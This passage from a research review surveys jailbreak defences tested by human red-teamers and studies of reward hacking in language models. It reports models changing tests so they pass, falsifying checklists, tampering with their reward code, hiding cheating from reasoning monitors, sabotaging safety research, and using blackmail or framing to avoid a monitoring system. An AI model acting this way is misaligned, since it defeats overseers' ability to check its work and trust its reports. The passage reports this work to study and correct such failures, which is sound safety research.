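Human attackers still broke the defence. Sheshadri and colleagues found successful prompts by hand. In a 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues, human testers beat the combined automated attacks by at least 19.6 percentage points on three public models, including one with latent adversarial training. Training against disturbances of a limited size around known requests evidently does not cover everything a person can do with words over several turns.

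### Classifiers that read the whole exchange

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and use a separate classifier to monitor the conversation. Anthropic's earlier design, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Each could miss harm that was visible only when the input and output were read together. An attacker could scatter a harmful request among harmless material, or have the model answer in coded language that looked innocent without the question.

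Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced this pair with an *exchange classifier*, which checks the answer in the context of the conversation as the model writes it. They let an input classifier read the answer as well, without any special training for the new role, so any improvement came mainly from what the classifier could read and not from new examples of attacks.

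Human testers then attacked the finished systems, trying to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Queries by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries |
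|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Cheaper two-stage exchange system | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

The rate roughly halved, but the counts are small. If the first two systems were equally vulnerable and each query had the same chance of success, the exchange classifier would do at least this well by chance about a quarter of the time. The two-stage system had a matching rate, which makes luck a less likely explanation, although that system also used newer classifiers and slightly different questions. The testers took an average of 27 hours to find each attack that got answers to all eight questions from the older system, and 100 hours to find the only one that did so against the exchange classifier.

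These tests are closer to the tests with fresh attackers in Go than most tests of language models are, because the testers could keep adapting to the defence. The exchange classifier reads the user's earlier messages and the new answer together, so it is unclear from these tests which missing context mattered. The classifier's advantage could come from recognising a plan that developed over several turns, or from decoding a disguised answer to a single request. A tester could separate the two by hiding the earlier turns from the classifier while keeping the latest request and answer.

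A later version added a check of the model's internal signals that took little compute. This version flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and in more than 1,700 hours of testing, testers found no attack that answered all eight questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model. Testers in the bounty programme had not found such an attack on the two-stage system either, but Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with considerable effort and automated tools.

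## Retraining language models that learned to game their rewards

A language model that is rewarded for passing tests may learn to change the tests instead of fixing the program. Researchers use the term *reward hacking* when a model scores well without doing the intended task. The changed test is the visible failure, but the agent may have stopped trying to fix the program many steps earlier. The model may also have learned to cheat in an earlier stage of training, and retraining could miss either cause.

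### How a penalty reaches earlier steps

An agent often gets a single reward at the end of a long run, and the training method has to divide the credit or blame among the steps. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of this problem, cites a software-engineering set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per run.

GRPO makes several attempts at the same task and compares their rewards. If attempt i earns the reward rᵢ, its credit is

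Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

where r̄ is the average reward of the group and σ is the standard deviation. As *VeriGate* (2026) points out, every step of the attempt gets this same credit.

*Process supervision* scores each step separately. In the version that *CAPO* (2025) describes, a step's credit is typically the sum of the scores from that step onwards, so a penalty on one step also lowers the credit of earlier steps. A developer could instead apply each score only to its own step.

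PPO, another common method, trains a value estimate alongside the model. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), PPO combines changes in this estimate over many steps, using a setting, λ, that works much as it does in eligibility traces. If λ is 0 and later rewards count in full, a step's credit is the change in the value estimate across that step plus any reward given at that step.

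Suppose developers want to stop an agent from changing tests. The agent makes four attempts at a task. Three are honest and earn 1, and the fourth changes the tests and earns 0. The average is 0.75 and σ is 0.43, so GRPO gives each honest attempt about +0.58 and the hacking attempt −1.73. For process supervision, let the score be −1 for changing the tests and 0 for everything else (leaving out the normalisation). For PPO, let the value estimate start at 0.75, rise to 0.8 when the agent finds the bug, drop to 0.2 when it starts looking for weaknesses in the tests, and reach 0 when it changes them. The steps of the hacking attempt then receive:

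| Step | GRPO | Step score, own step only | Step scores, summed | PPO, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads the task | −1.73 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 2. Finds the bug | −1.73 | 0 | −1 | +0.05 |
| 3. Looks for weaknesses in the tests | −1.73 | 0 | −1 | −0.6 |
| 4. Changes the tests | −1.73 | −1 | −1 | −0.2 |
| 5. Reports success | −1.73 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When each score counts only for its own step, the penalty applies only to the visible offence. The agent may keep looking for weaknesses at step 3, which would be an earlier-state gap. The gap is harmless if the agent always stops before step 4, but while looking, the agent may also find a way to cheat that the scorer doesn't detect.

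GRPO and the summed scores also penalize the sound work in steps 1 and 2. In Zhang's example, an agent makes one wrong tool call at turn 3, and dozens of correct actions then receive the same penalty as the mistake.

This does less damage than the table suggests, because GRPO also trains on the honest attempts. If all four attempts began with the same first two steps, those steps received +0.58 three times and −1.73 once, which adds up to about zero. Step 3 occurred only in the hacking attempt, so its penalty remains. With enough attempts, GRPO can therefore find an earlier cause without anyone pointing it out, much as outcome targets do. With only a few attempts, GRPO would also penalize a sound step that happened to occur only in the hacking one.

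PPO assigns most of the penalty to step 3, but only because the value estimate in the example already drops at that step. If the estimate stayed high until the offence itself, PPO would assign the penalty to step 4.

GRPO also teaches the model nothing when every attempt earns the same reward, because every credit is then zero. Suppose the agent first learns a patch, in which it stops just before changing the tests and then completes the task honestly. All four attempts now earn 1, so step 3 receives no more correction however often it occurs. The Go defender that won 97% of its games had the same problem, since it had little left to gain from changing its early moves.

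Zhang recommends measuring a step's contribution by restoring the exact state before it, trying an alternative, and comparing the average results of the two continuations. Feeding the earlier text back into the model is not enough if files or web pages have since changed. Logs alone may not be enough to tell whether an action helped. Zhang constructs two cases with identical logs in which the same action raises the expected reward by one half in one and lowers it by one half in the other. The restoring method could also locate the last avoidable state in an agent's run, which is the latest point from which some alternative still leads to an honest result.

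### Penalizing the plan instead of the act

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so a developer could try to correct the plan at step 3 by penalizing bad reasoning. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Baker and colleagues used a second model to monitor the reasoning of coding agents. The monitor detected reward hacking substantially better than checking only the agents' actions did. But under strong training pressure to satisfy the monitor, the agents kept cheating while writing reasoning that looked harmless. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) likewise describes a model that cheated less at first, then resumed cheating once it had learned to hide it.

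These penalties apply to a step before the offence, but they act on what the monitor can read. Correcting the model earlier in the run doesn't help if it can satisfy the correction by changing its words. The correction can also deprive the developer of a good way to detect the problem.

### From flattery to rewriting the reward

Reward hacking can also develop over several stages of training. Denison and colleagues (2024) built a series of five tasks in which a model could earn reward dishonestly, with each task calling for worse behaviour than the last. McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) described the series and ran their own version of it in *Honesty to Subterfuge*. The model could earn reward by agreeing with a user's opinions in the first task, by flattery in a task with tools in the second, by falsifying a checklist to make unfinished work look complete in the third and fourth,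 and by rewriting the code that calculates its own reward (*reward tampering*) in the fifth.

The training method was *expert iteration*, in which the model attempts a task many times and the developers fine-tune it on the attempts that earned a high reward before moving to the next task. The last task serves only as a test. Denison and colleagues found that models trained this way could go from flattery to reward tampering without being trained on tampering.

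Would retraining a model to stop the mild forms of reward gaming also remove the severe ones? This reverses the usual question about patches, because the correction is made at the early stage and tested at the late one. Such retraining is like fitting the strainer in Ohno's example after metal scraps have worn down the pump shaft. The strainer prevents further wear, but the pump is still weak.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports a related test. Its method pairs a model that learns to exploit rewards with an auditor that learns to detect the exploits. Training a model to game code tests raised its rate of *sycophancy*, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training it on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. Using the method against sycophancy alone also reduced code gaming, but only by about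 a fifth, from 61.3% to 48.2%.

That leaves most of the more serious behaviour in place, but in this experiment sycophancy was a different exploit from code gaming, not an earlier stage of it, so the result fits a variant gap. The auditor's performance also fits one. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.75 to 0.77 when transferred between sycophancy and a preference for long answers, but only 0.55 to 0.62 when code gaming was involved. Detection carried over best between exploits that the model represented in similar ways.

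A model may reach the severe form of gaming without going through the mild stages. McKee-Reid and colleagues gave untrained versions of four OpenAI models several attempts at the fourth task within one conversation, showing them their reward and asking them to reflect after each failure. GPT-4o-mini never falsified the checklist in 10,000 single attempts, but it did so in 2% of these conversations. The rate reached 97% for the most susceptible model. If a model can find the severe form through reflection, retraining on flattery would close only one route to it.

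The repeat of the training series gave weaker results than the original. With ordinary expert iteration, GPT-4o-mini never tampered with its reward, and two of three runs stopped early because the model produced too few successful attempts to train on. When the training attempts included reflection, the model tampered in two of three runs, though very rarely. The experiment was small and used one model, and none of these runs tried to remove the gaming by retraining.

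### Cheating that lies dormant between stages

A developer can at least notice a mild early stage, but in *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), the early cause was almost invisible. In the paper's task, an arithmetic puzzle, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. It writes its answer in one program file, and a second file checks it. The model can edit both files, so it can cheat by changing the puzzle or the check. Researchers can easily verify whether the answer is really correct, so they can measure cheating exactly.

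Khalifa and colleagues first fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model. They kept every solution that passed the check, including the roughly 1.2% that passed by cheating. The fine-tuned models began reinforcement learning with a hacking rate close to zero, but several started to cheat within 100 training steps. Two of these, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, cheated more than 96% of the time in the final evaluation.

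As a control, eight models went through reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning. Only two learned to cheat, and neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Qwen3-8B was among them. In a further experiment with smaller models, 5%, 10% or 20% of the 2,000 fine-tuning examples showed cheating. Models that saw a larger share began to cheat sooner. Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated even after fine-tuning on data that included cheating, so such examples are not always enough to make a model learn to cheat.

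A developer who tested these models between the two stages would have found almost nothing to patch. By the time a later patch targeted the cheating, reinforcement learning would have turned a rare habit into the model's usual behaviour. Removing the 1.2% of examples beforehand would probably be easier, although the usual filter let them through because it keeps whatever passes the tests.

### Safety training that repaired chat but not agent work

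Anthropic studied a more serious consequence in a November 2025 paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues on reward hacking in its production training environments. Golechha, Black and Bloom outline the method in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The Anthropic researchers taught a pretrained model ways to cheat, either through invented documents in its training data or descriptions in its prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the cheats worked. One cheat ended the program with a success code before any test could run. Another altered the test report so that it always showed "passed".

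Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in tests unrelated to passing code checks. They sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share their developers' aims. Researchers use the term *emergent misalignment* for cases where training on one narrow kind of misconduct leads to many others.

The developers then tried to repair these models with ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts. As summarised in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), misconduct fell to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the earlier misconduct remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent. A developer who ran only the chat tests would have concluded that the repair was complete.

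The more successful remedy, *inoculation prompting*, was applied during the reinforcement learning itself. The training prompt tells the model that cheating is acceptable in this task. The model still learns to cheat, but as something its developers allow. The proposed explanation is that text on the internet links cheating with bad character, so a model that cheats against its instructions may come to act like a bad character in general. Telling the model that cheating is allowed would break that link. According to Dubiński and colleagues, inoculation reduced the broader misconduct by 75–90% in tests that did not include that prompt. It did not work when the developers rewrote the prompts of finished runs and fine-tuned the model on those, which again left misconduct mainly in agent tasks.

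This looks like good evidence for fixing an earlier cause. Safety training tried to correct the misconduct after it had formed, while inoculation changed what the model learned as it began to cheat. But the two results use different measures, so 75–90% and "up to 70% remaining" can't be fairly compared.

### Two attempts to repeat the result

Outside researchers have had mixed success reproducing these findings. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, trained four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, along with controls that went through the same training with the cheats disabled. Most of the models learned to cheat, but misconduct beyond the cheating was inconsistent. In one test, an agent could get its trading programme expanded by framing a human colleague for breaking the law. One 7-billion-parameter model did so in 65% of cases after training, yet its misconduct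 rates in three other tests were only 2.5% to 5.5%. Its control also became slightly more prone to misconduct, which makes the effect of cheating less certain.

Inoculation showed no clear benefit. The 7-billion-parameter model was trained with six versions of the prompt, and inoculated runs had the worst scores on two of the tests. However, each version had only one run, and the model showed little misconduct for inoculation to prevent.

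Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, did reproduce the benefit of inoculation prompting. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so that cheating was the way to pass. The controls trained on a version with the loopholes closed. Each condition had four or five runs. A misconduct score combined ten measures, including whether the model would use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system and whether it would frame a colleague. Models that learned to cheat scored clearly worse than the controls. Models that cheated under an inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

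Jose and Stastny then tried a fix before any reinforcement learning, training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and close loopholes. If the earliest fix were the best, this should have worked at least as well as the prompt.

The model seemed to accept the documents' favorable view of reward hacking. It spoke well of reward hacking, defended that view in debates and approved of its own cheating. After reinforcement learning, however, it behaved worse than cheating models that had never seen the documents. Its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those models, where higher is worse. Inoculation prompts still helped it, although one worked unreliably.

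Despite this failure, such documents can affect later training. In a second experiment, documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. After learning to cheat, the model justified its moral choices by their consequences much more often. Neither the documents alone nor the cheating alone had this effect. Jose and Stastny conclude that the documents could create a new association but could not override the existing one between cheating and misconduct, and may even have strengthened it. They used one model and little text compared with pretraining, so more text might work.

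This result fits poorly with the hypothesis about earlier causes. The documents came before the inoculation prompt and carried much the same message, but only the prompt worked. Success depended on whether the remedy changed what the model learned from cheating, and acting earlier did not guarantee that. The model's own statements were also misleading, since they suggested that the documents had worked.

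### A gap between contexts

The strongest evidence in this area may concern variant gaps rather than earlier steps in a failure chain. A model has a variant gap if it behaves well in chat but badly in agent work, or the reverse, because its safety training covered only one kind of situation. Neither setting comes before the other in the chain.

Dubiński and colleagues show that such gaps arise even when there is only one question and one answer, so there is no earlier step that the training could have missed. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers when it was asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when it was asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry.

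They also tested a repair like Anthropic's. They first trained GPT-4o on code with hidden security flaws, which is known to cause broad misconduct, and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. Afterwards the model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but the rate was about ten times higher when it had to format its answers as code.

Even after this tenfold increase, only 0.41% of answers were misaligned. In the original work on this effect, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time without coding cues and 65% with them. The prompts may not have been identical, but the later training evidently removed nearly all the misconduct in both settings. Mixing harmless chat into the training data from the start worked much less well. When one fifth of the data was insecure code, misaligned answers were rare in ordinary tests but reached 22.3% under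 the coding prompt.

Inoculation can also leave behavior that a prompt can bring back. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data, a small part of which led it to adopt an Adolf Hitler persona when a question asked for a particular answer format. Without inoculation, the model gave Hitler's name as its own in 31% of answers to such questions. The researchers then repeated the training with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. This suppressed the persona in nine of ten runs when the test omitted the instruction. Including the instruction in the test raised the rate to nearly 100%, and in some runs even an instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters brought the persona back.

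The method in Anthropic's study may be safer than this, because its models trained on their own attempts and wrote out their reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues tested these two features separately, using models trained to give wrong answers to trivia questions. When the test included the inoculation prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time after training on another model's answers and 11.6% after training on its own. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 18.4% in the ordinary set-up and 3.1% when the training data included reasoning. Training on the same data with the reasoning removed gave a rate of 6.3%, so the reasoning itself accounts for only part of the improvement. None of these tests used reinforcement learning.

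*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaces the written instruction with a specially trained label that ordinary text can't reproduce, to try to remove the trigger. This reduced the problem for reward hacks, but on one set of coding problems, a plain description of the cheat still triggered it in two of three models. The method failed on two other tasks.

Context may not be the only reason chat training failed to prevent misconduct in long agent tasks. These tasks also take many steps, so a model may commit to a harmful plan well before the act that a test counts as misconduct. The training could have failed because the setting was unfamiliar, because the model made the deciding choice earlier, or both, and a single misconduct rate for the whole task isn't enough to determine which.

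A tester could find out whether the gap comes from the setting or from earlier states by writing the same dilemma in three forms: a chat question, an agent task that takes one action, and an agent task that takes twenty. If safety training fixes the model's behavior in the chat question but not in the one-action task, the gap comes from the setting, since a single action leaves no room for an earlier mistake. If it fixes both of those but not the twenty-action task, the tester should restore the long runs at each step and compare the model's next action before and after safety training. If the gap comes from earlier states, the trained model would refuse the final act when started just before it, but would still take the steps that lead there.
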